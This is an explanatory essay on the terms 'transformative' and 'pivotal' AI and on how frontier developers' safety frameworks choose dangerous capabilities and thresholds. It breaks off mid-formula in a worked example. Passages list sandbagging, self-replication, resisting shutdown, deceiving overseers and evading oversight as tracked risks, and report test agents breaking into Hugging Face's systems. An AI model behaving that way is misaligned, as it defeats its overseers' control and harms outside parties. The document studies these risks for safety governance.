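# Pivotal and transformative capabilities as a test of which AI systems need safety scrutiny

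## What "transformative" and "pivotal" mean

Some abilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system matter far more for safety than others because they could cause, or make possible, a very large change in the world. The ability to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, or to do the work of the engineers who build the system's successor, raises many more safety questions than the ability to write better poetry. Developers of the most capable systems use this difference to decide which abilities to test for in a new model and which safeguards to put in place before release.

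The practice draws on two older ideas. "Transformative AI" was a philanthropic grantmaker's name for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. "Pivotal act" comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what their makers intend. A pivotal act is an action, taken with powerful AI, that makes a large positive difference to the very long-run future. The compound "pivotal transformative AI" is not an established term and has no agreed definition.

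### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Open Philanthropy Project, a US grantmaking organisation, was then about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main causes. Karnofsky chose this comparison by asking how large a cause's impact could be in the most extreme case. For US policy, the organisation had considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought a larger comparison was fair for AI because two such transitions had happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300, and new technologies and ideas seemed to have driven both.

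The rough definition leaves a great deal to judgement, so Karnofsky added a longer one. Under it, an AI system counts as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of the world's wages, or both.
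- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

He called this version "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The three descriptions also differ in when anyone could apply them. An economist could in principle check the one about jobs before a system had changed anything, by testing the system on a sample of occupations and comparing costs. The other two depend on what people later decide drove the transition.

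Two earlier terms for very advanced AI define it by comparison with human ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence" is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term. A system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it lacked most human abilities. He included such systems for two reasons. Their benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence and would still deserve attention. He also based his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years partly on there being many routes to it, some of which would not require reproducing most functions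 of the human brain.

A drawback of this breadth is that the same ability can be transformative in one course of history and not in another. One of his examples is AI that interprets large amounts of data cheaply, which could bring a leap in surveillance. He wrote that whether this would count as transformative would depend on how it played out.

Many readers also took the definition to mean something much smaller than he intended. Open Philanthropy later published a clarification, attributing the misreading partly to the phrase "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger than any produced by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, and larger than those from the second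 and third industrial revolutions that the phrase implies. A footnote adds that by 1810 most of the industrial revolution's effects still lay ahead but may already have been all but guaranteed. AI could likewise lock in a transition decades before it showed up in statistics, and a policy adopted only then might come too late to alter its course.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, welcome a term that does not depend on human-level ability, but they find it unclear what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. They compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying how radical, and another covers everything between a narrow task and superintelligence. Definitions still vary. *Concepts in advanced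 AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists six definitions of transformative AI, including software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone drew on economic history to define "transformative" more precisely. They suggest that transformative technologies all lead to "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would very likely cost lives on a catastrophic scale. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently altered how great powers weigh the decision to go to war. The two differ in breadth, since electricity changed almost every part of life and nuclear weapons changed only a few. The industrial revolution was more extreme than either, changing the long-run trends in health, income and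 energy use. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used these distinctions to define three levels of transformative change.

| Level | Change the AI could bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
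| Radically transformative AI | As above, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The scheme clarifies the lower levels more than the highest, which is still defined by comparison with the two revolutions, the very comparison that needed explaining. It also gives the name "transformative AI" to the middle level, well below the bar Karnofsky had set, so two people can now use the same term for changes of very different size. But separating the levels makes it easier to ask whether milder transformations come first. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that steam power grew from one technology into a radical change, while nuclear weapons did not lead to anything broader. If radically transformative AI could arrive without the milder stages, society would have no warning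 signs.

### Pivotal acts

A "transformative" change can be good or bad, whereas "pivotal", as now used, implies a good one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote up the idea in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practical terms, a pivotal act ensures that AI development turns out well for humanity, or makes that far more likely.

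In one of the article's examples, an AI can build molecular machines but cannot model human minds in any detail. Its operators use it to upload fifty researchers (copy their brains into computers) and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each researcher about 27 years of thinking time per calendar day. Although the researchers might still fail to solve the alignment problem, the act counts as pivotal because without it they would have been working at ordinary speed, in a race with the rest of the world. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not count, because the danger from later AI systems would be the same.

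Arbital also illustrates the difference between pivotal and merely desirable events by comparing AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that goes well, and a black ace is one that goes badly. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

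Yudkowsky made "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people should resist stretching, because he worried about incentives. If a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", an applicant who would rather write a manageable paper on robotic cars and unemployed truck drivers can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile to one another, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every step is correct, the effect on the final outcome would be slight, because truckers' unemployment is one of a great many influences on world growth. In the example of the uploaded researchers, by contrast, there would be no uploads at all without the act. Arbital treats that contrast as the sign of a real pivotal act, which fairly directly produces something different in kind from what would otherwise have happened.

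Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered any event of this magnitude, whether it saved the world or destroyed it. Alignment researchers had no precise word for the good events alone, so they reserved "pivotal" for those and used "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones. Some people missed the change. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post on the resulting confusion, says the term spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the article.

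The first of those conversations, in September 2021, shows what an ability must do to count as pivotal. While arguing with Ngo about how hard alignment is, Yudkowsky described a best case in which, for three months to two years, only a few groups have AI that would destroy the world if someone scaled it up. During that time, one of them would have to use its AI to stop everyone else from destroying the world. As a stand-in for the power required, he named an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines and melts every GPU, the type of chip AI systems run on. He added that he did not plan to do this.

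Richard Ngo, the other participant, suggested that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would plausibly be much easier to build safely. He said he would switch to that line of research at once if someone found a pivotal act that needed only machine-readable proofs, but he knew of none. Ngo then turned to scientific research more generally. Yudkowsky replied that science requires a system to form hypotheses about the real world and often to plan experiments, and he agreed with Ngo that the need for people to understand and judge the results is a further difficulty. A system that only looked for patterns in data from someone else's particle collider would avoid some of these difficulties, but he could see no pivotal act that it would make possible.

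So an ability, however impressive, is pivotal only if it would suffice for some pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, a page of personal notes on Issa Rice's wiki, says that theorem proving is "not a pivotal capability" because it is unclear how anyone would perform a pivotal act with it. The page is a weak source for the phrase, since it marks its definition as a guess and lists the relation between pivotal acts and pivotal capabilities among the things to clarify. But its reasoning is clearly the same as in the 2021 exchange.

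Although the definition includes a good intention, a system that could melt every GPU on Earth could also do immense harm under other instructions, or under none. Arbital has a separate term, "advanced agent", for a system with enough cognitive capacity to cause an event of this magnitude, whether good or bad. Anyone deciding what to guard against will care about the harmful uses of an ability at least as much as the world-saving one.

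Some people in the field reject the pivotal framing altogether. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo remarked in passing that it "builds in doom by default". Other critics argue that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic feats. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defence, each of which keeps some failures from spreading, rather than by one decisive intervention. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* similarly proposes that humanity could change course through many acts by many people and institutions. This would require more coordination, but the essay suggests that it may be more practicable and involve less extreme risk-taking.

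Defenders answer that several somewhat helpful plans can together leave the world as exposed as before, and that requiring a pivotal act at least forces a planner to say how the danger ends. They also doubt the power-plant comparison, arguing that a general rule about complex systems is little guide to advanced AI, which would be a new kind of event. The critics concede that it is worth asking where safety finally comes from, but they dispute that it must come from an event that anyone would recognise as decisive at the time.

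The critics have a point that the category's boundaries are unclear. The card example has clear cases at 51% and 90% but no line between them, and Arbital also lists borderline cases, such as a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies. This vagueness matters little when a funder is sorting research proposals by importance, but it is a bigger problem for a company deciding whether a particular model needs extra protection.

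### From outcomes to abilities

A more basic difficulty is that "transformative" and "pivotal" both describe outcomes. Whether an AI system was transformative depends on what happens to society after its release, and whether an act was pivotal depends on its effects in the very long run. A developer has to judge its model before any of this happens, often before a single customer has used it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the word "potential" in each of their levels because nobody can be certain in advance what effect a type of system will have. Before release, a developer can assess that potential by examining what the model is able to do.

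Lawyers writing about regulation reach the same conclusion. LawAI says one criterion for a good legal definition is that people can tell whether a model falls under it, ideally before deployment or even before development. The review sorts terms for advanced AI by what they describe: the form of the system, the technical route to it, its effect on society, or specific critical capabilities. It considers definitions based on critical capabilities the most promising for regulation, because they identify the intermediate abilities that would be enough to produce large effects. Examples from existing lists include cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, gaining access to weapons, long-range planning and building new AI systems.

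Here, safety-relevant capabilities are the abilities that a developer singles out for testing and safeguards because they could lead to an extreme outcome. The category is wider than that of pivotal capabilities because it includes abilities that could not be used to save the world, such as helping with a biological attack. Laws and company policies still refer to outcomes when they set levels of severity. Testing the model alone can show whether it has a dangerous ability, but a catastrophe also requires that someone, or the system itself, uses that ability and that existing defences fail.

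The models at issue are mostly **frontier models**, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. This description is hard to turn into a rule, and LawAI distinguishes three approaches. The first counts the computation used in training, and one proposal sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. This figure is easy to check but may not track the abilities that cause concern. The second compares a model with the best existing ones, so the threshold moves with every release, and a dangerous model drops out of the category once better ones overtake it. The third names particular dangerous capabilities. It comes closest to what regulators care about, but it works only if someone can devise tests that detect those capabilities.

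A **frontier safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it watches for, how it tests for them and how it responds when they appear. Its main use is to settle that response in advance. A company that finds a worrying result a week before a planned launch has strong commercial reasons to explain it away. If it has already stated publicly which results would count and what it would do about them, outsiders can check whether it follows its policy. The developer also has to choose which capabilities to list, because each takes time and expertise to test for, and any it leaves out may get no dedicated test at all.

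Within a framework, a **capability threshold** is a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards or other duties apply. In biology, for example, a model's abilities can range from giving textbook answers to providing step-by-step help in a laboratory. A developer might set its threshold at the point where a model lets a person with basic training do what would otherwise take an expert, and commit to tighter security and restricted access from there on. The critics' complaint about "pivotal" applies here too, since ability grows by degrees and the duties begin at a single point. But if a threshold is worded precisely enough, testers can check whether a model has reached it before the model has changed anything in the world. People disagree about whether anyone can choose the right point before such models exist.

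## Choosing which capabilities to watch

Developers cannot test a new model for everything it might be able to do, so they start with the harms they most want to prevent and work back to the abilities that would make those harms possible. They first decide how severe a harm must be for them to consider it. Then they write a **threat model**, a step-by-step account of how such a harm would happen, who or what would cause it, and what stands in the way. Most threat models include a step at which people who want to cause the harm now fail. Developers watch for any ability that would let those people complete that step.

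### How bad an outcome must be

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the bar at "severe harm". By its definition, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies. It says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

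Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used nearly the same figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It defined a "catastrophe" as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic counted only direct damage and called broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect role important but outside the policy's scope. The company has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, so the 2023 figures describe only the original policy.

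OpenAI uses a much lower bar in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers, among other risks, a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An attack on a chemical plant that killed 200 people would exceed the threshold for deaths but fall well short of "severe harm" in the company's own policy. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the new document in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

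The words "single incident" matter for harms that accumulate. A thousand automated thefts of $5 million each would cost $5 billion in total, but none would come near $1 billion on its own. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

Google describes levels of harm in words, whereas OpenAI uses numbers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe", and sets a threshold for each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in a newsletter by staff of the research centre GovAI, objects that Google does not explain how the two differ in practice. Since the two CBRN thresholds differ in little else, an outsider cannot tell which one a given result should trigger.

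All these thresholds are far below "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense. Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of annual world economic output. A disaster could kill thousands of times more people than OpenAI's threshold requires and still not amount to a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, just as the two world wars did not.

However, the companies' figures are minimums. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst catastrophes could be far larger than its examples, and one of OpenAI's threat models, for a new and highly transmissible pathogen, involves millions of deaths. A low minimum gives earlier notice if, as seems likely, models that could help kill thousands of people arrive before models that could remake the economy. It is also easier to apply than "transformative", because people can usually agree on whether an event would kill thousands.

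### From a harm to an ability

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. A capability that would be useful in a laboratory belongs in the definition only if the model could not cause the harm without it.

OpenAI, for example, divides the process of creating a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. At each stage, the threat modeller asks what would stop a novice working with a known biological agent today. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Published work may explain the theory, but laboratory procedures go wrong in ways that a novice cannot diagnose, and someone planning an attack has few experts to ask. The capability to watch for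 is therefore expert-level troubleshooting help. In its later framework, OpenAI describes this as accurate, detailed information, relevant to the situation, that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals.

OpenAI's evaluations follow from that account. They cover sensitive information at all five stages, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work, and test whether a model can use tools directly, for example to order precursor materials over the internet.

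Cyber attacks face a different obstacle: capable attackers already exist, but each operation takes skilled labour, which limits how much they can do. OpenAI therefore watches for models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model could reach that level with only the abilities of a good human hacker, and the danger would come from the number of attacks.

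The ability to do AI research fits the method less well, since better research does not injure anyone. Google lists it because it could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks, and calls it a "cross-cutting risk factor" for several paths to harm. OpenAI worries that new abilities could appear faster than its staff could find and handle the risks that come with them. In this threat model, defenders would lose the time they now have to notice a problem and respond, and harm could then come by any route. AI research is also the listed ability closest to Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI, which included systems that do the work of human scientists unaided.

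A threat model also affects the choice of protections. Google reasons that people with low to medium resources would gain the most help with CBRN weapons, and that they are unlikely to be able to mount a serious attempt to steal a model. It therefore recommends a middling level of security for a model that reaches the CBRN threshold, and keeps its highest level for one that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers.

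Companies rely heavily on judgement when choosing which capabilities to watch. OpenAI calls its process a "holistic risk assessment", which draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and the US government. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat models. Google publishes its capability levels with a short rationale for the security each one needs, but Frontier Risk argues that Google should do more to justify the levels themselves.

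### OpenAI's five criteria

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it published explicit criteria for its main list, the "Tracked Categories". These are the areas in which it measures a model's abilities at each major release and prepares safeguards in advance. OpenAI drew partly on a framework by Meta, the owner of Facebook, in writing them. A capability belongs on the list if it creates a risk that meets all five:

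1. The risk is *plausible*: someone can identify a causal path to severe harm that frontier AI would enable.
2. It is *measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. It is *severe*: at least one plausible threat model in the area reaches the severity bar.
4. It is *net new*: people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with those actors, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
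5. It is *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Biological weapons meet the criteria. The account of the novice in the laboratory provides the causal path, and questions and tasks drawn from the five stages can serve as tests, though it is hard to know how well such tests predict success in a real laboratory. The harm could be severe, since OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could cause millions of deaths. The fourth criterion, novelty, is less obviously met, because governments built biological weapons long before language models existed. But the criterion takes account of who is acting, so a known pathogen in the hands of a novice would count as new. As for remedies, OpenAI says that society would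 have few safeguards against an agent that spreads easily and kills many of those it infects.

Nuclear weapons do not meet all the criteria, although their effects are clearly severe and immediate. OpenAI tracked them in its first framework and removed them from the main list in 2025. It does not say which criterion they fail, but its explanation suggests two. The risk is hard to measure because much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is secret. The company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and testers who may not know the right answers would struggle to write a good test. The causal path from AI advice to a weapon is also weak, because a builder needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which better advice does not provide. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and says it will consult US national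 security officials about how to assess the danger.

Under the measurability criterion, an area can drop off OpenAI's main list because nobody can test for the harm, even though the danger has not changed. OpenAI presumably included the criterion because a threshold without a test would never trigger anything.

The fixed date in the fourth criterion keeps a company from overlooking risk that builds up gradually. If the company compared each model only with the one before, a long series of small improvements could greatly increase risk without any single model appearing to add much. Google similarly uses a world without generative AI as its baseline when it measures how much a model helps attackers. Both companies consider rival models later, when deciding how much protection is enough. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system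 without equivalent safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change publicly, and if its own safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

### Where the lists differ

Lists of this kind are now common. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and found that most describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The current lists from OpenAI and Google both include biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack and AI research. They differ on harms that are harder to measure or slower to unfold, and OpenAI's two documents also differ from each other.

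| Area | OpenAI's own policy (April 2025) | OpenAI's document for regulators (May 2026) | Google's policy (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Included, with tiers | Critical level, plus a lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Included under CBRN, threat models still under research | Same levels as biological and chemical weapons |
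| Cyber attack | Tracked | Included, with tiers | Critical level |
| AI research and self-improvement | Tracked | Included under loss of control | Two critical levels |
| Escaping or undermining human control | Under research | Included, with mostly exploratory tiers | Lower tracked level only |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Dropped | Included, with no tiers | Exploratory critical level |

Much of the difference on human control comes from how each company groups the risks. OpenAI had a single category called "Model Autonomy" until 2025, when it made self-improvement a separate category because it judged the risk to be distinct, plausible, new and potentially irremediable. It moved the remaining parts to its research list because their threat models were not yet mature enough. In 2026, Google instead merged AI research and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers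 did not intend, into a single domain. Frontier Risk suggests that Google did this because the two have similar threat models and need similar protections.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion drew attention partly because the company's recent models had, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), already risen to "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels in the same revision, saying they had played no practical part in its work.

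OpenAI gave two main reasons. First, it said persuasion does not fit its criteria, because the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe. Second, it said many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and laws for showing where content came from. OpenAI said it would handle the rest by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating influence operations.

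The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from doing its part. He also recalls that OpenAI's earlier "Critical" level described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. A model that could do this to officials, soldiers or bank staff might well cause harm above the severity bar, so the case for dropping the category is stronger for the persuasive abilities models had in 2025 than for those the old threshold described.

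Five months later, Google added the category that OpenAI had removed. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported the new category, "harmful manipulation", which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for it, some involving human participants.

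The two companies see the harm similarly. Google DeepMind writes that manipulation would do its damage relatively slowly and that society has workable defences against it, which is close to OpenAI's point about societal solutions. Google DeepMind therefore concludes that it need not impose the most costly security on such a model, but it keeps the threshold, which it labels exploratory and says may change substantially.

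Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to address manipulation again. Its document for regulators lists manipulation as one of four risk categories, covering election interference and coordinated campaigns to undermine democratic processes. But OpenAI sets no tiers for it there, and maintains that monitoring after release will often work better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which leave traces across many accounts, but less reassuring for a model that could manipulate a few important people in private conversation.

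### Watching without a threshold

OpenAI's answer to risks that fail its criteria is a second list, the "Research Categories", for which it has set no capability thresholds. Some are there because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. Others would do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards that the company relies on elsewhere. For each of them OpenAI undertakes to develop the threat models, improve the methods of measurement and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Besides nuclear and radiological weapons, the list contains:

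- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in a safety test from how the model performs in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown;
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in the code that controls the model.

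OpenAI may still respond to a capability on this list. If a model is capable of long-range autonomy and has crossed a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI may require a separate report on safeguards against the model itself. If testers find sandbagging, they may assume the best score that the model could plausibly have achieved. OpenAI calls these responses only "potential" and sets no level of ability at which any of them becomes compulsory.

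Google's "tracked capability levels", introduced in April 2026, are thresholds set at a lower level of harm than its critical capability levels. A model that reaches one goes through a proportionate version of the risk process used for those levels. Google has defined one for CBRN weapons and another for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches the second when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk uses of the model inside the company.

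Frontier Risk welcomes these levels because they prompt action before a risk becomes severe. But it calls the definition of the second level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached that level. Google has committed to respond at a poorly specified point, while OpenAI avoids naming one, so an outsider would find it hard to show that either company had acted too late.

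### Dangers that nobody has described

A list built from threat models can contain only dangers that someone has thought of. Google looks for "foreseeable" paths to harm, and OpenAI's first criterion requires an identifiable one. To address this limit, OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* provided for a dedicated team effort to find and add new kinds of risk, the "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version provides for periodic reviews of both its lists. Google says it also continues to look for further domains, using outside research and its own catalogues of risk. These efforts can catch a danger only if it appears in research or minor incidents before it does serious damage.

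Other omissions are deliberate. Anthropic's 2023 policy left out indirect social harm, and OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes damage that builds up gradually and can still be repaired. As a result, a well-understood danger may go untested before release, just like an unknown one. A company might argue that other policies, or governments, are better placed to deal with slow harms.

A listed capability can also do harm in a setting that the safeguards do not cover. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cyber attack had been on OpenAI's list throughout, and OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the isolated environments meant to contain it. But at the lower of its two cyber thresholds, the framework called for safeguards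 against a misaligned model only for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of its more capable models, which takes an estimated 20% or so of the computing power being monitored. The company also says it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

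Developers can partly protect against gaps in their lists by watching for jumps in general ability. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks to help decide whether a new version of a model needs a fresh assessment, and considers broad abilities such as reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding. A sharp rise in these would suggest that unlisted abilities may have risen too, but testers would still not know which ones to look for.

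## Writing the threshold

After choosing a capability to watch, a developer has to state what level of it is too high. The developer can describe a scenario, such as a novice carrying out a cyber attack with a model's help, name a result on a test, or limit the probability of harm, as regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants do. A scenario is the easiest to write, and a probability is closest to what the public wants to know, but with any of the three, the developer still has to use judgment once the test results are in.

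### Scenarios, scores and probabilities

Most AI companies write their thresholds as scenarios. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds that developers had published. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2025, a model reaches the critical capability level for cyber attack when it provides "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a task, compared with a stated baseline without the model.

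The wording makes Google's concern clear, and it will not go out of date when attackers change their tools. But it does not specify how much uplift is sufficient, who receives it, or how likely the extra harm must be. Two teams of testers could both read the policy correctly, study the same results, and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

Other developers fill in some of these details. Amazon's threshold describes a "moderately skilled actor", for example someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyber attack, who could use the model to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The start-up Magic is more specific. One of its conditions is that a malicious but talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This gives testers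 the person, the budget and the deadline, but they still have to decide what chance is substantial, and they cannot try the experiment on a real power grid.

A test result removes some of that doubt. Meta links each of its scenarios to an "enabling capability". For an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, the capability is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. In these exercises, players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A developer can run the same challenges on every new model and compare the results, although Meta gives no pass mark. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this figure, and Jackson and colleagues write that they do not know why.

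A model's test score may not reflect the danger it poses. A model might solve practice challenges but fail against a live network that people are defending. But Jackson and colleagues warn that tests often underestimate what a model can do when determined attackers combine it with their own tools.

Precise thresholds can also be inconvenient for the company that writes them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company left out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

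The remaining form is a **risk threshold**, a stated probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator does not allow an activity to exceed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe several from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

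Many industries use a pair of limits like this. When a risk falls between the two, the operator must usually keep reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

AI companies have published severity levels, such as xAI's 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, without stating a maximum acceptable probability for harm that severe. Koessler and colleagues suggest how a complete threshold might read: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Comparing an estimated risk with such a limit is simple, so nearly all the judgement goes into making the estimate.

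### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues at the research centre GovAI recommend using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds. They consider training compute a rough proxy for risk and capability a better but still imperfect one, since harm also depends on attackers and defences. But testers can measure capability far more reliably than anyone can estimate risk.

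Under their proposal, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, or threat model. A complete risk model would be extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, so they can start with a few important scenarios. Finally, they look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check new AI models against it.

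Risk thresholds are attractive mainly because they apply to harm itself. A company that sets its cyber and biology thresholds separately may unknowingly accept far more expected deaths from one than from the other. If it expresses both as expected deaths, it can see the difference and spend its safety budget accordingly. A limit set early is also harder to explain away after an unwelcome test result.

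The method can also show that a threshold is too strict. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. An ability that is dangerous in principle may do little harm because other obstacles remain.

The difficulty is estimating the risk. AI has caused few large accidents from which to calculate frequencies. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. Companies also have a reason to produce a low estimate when a launch depends on it. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure. They still conclude that, for now, risk estimates should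 inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds.

Choosing the limit is also hard. Some regulators have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits, but most seem to have copied limits from other industries. The acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI company could therefore find a precedent for almost any limit in that range.

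### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the derivation works and how fragile it is. Suppose that, without a new model, the chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people is 1 in 10,000 per year. Suppose also that the model would double this chance, and that society will tolerate at most five extra expected deaths per year from the model. The extra expected deaths are

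*p* × (*f* − 1) × *D*,

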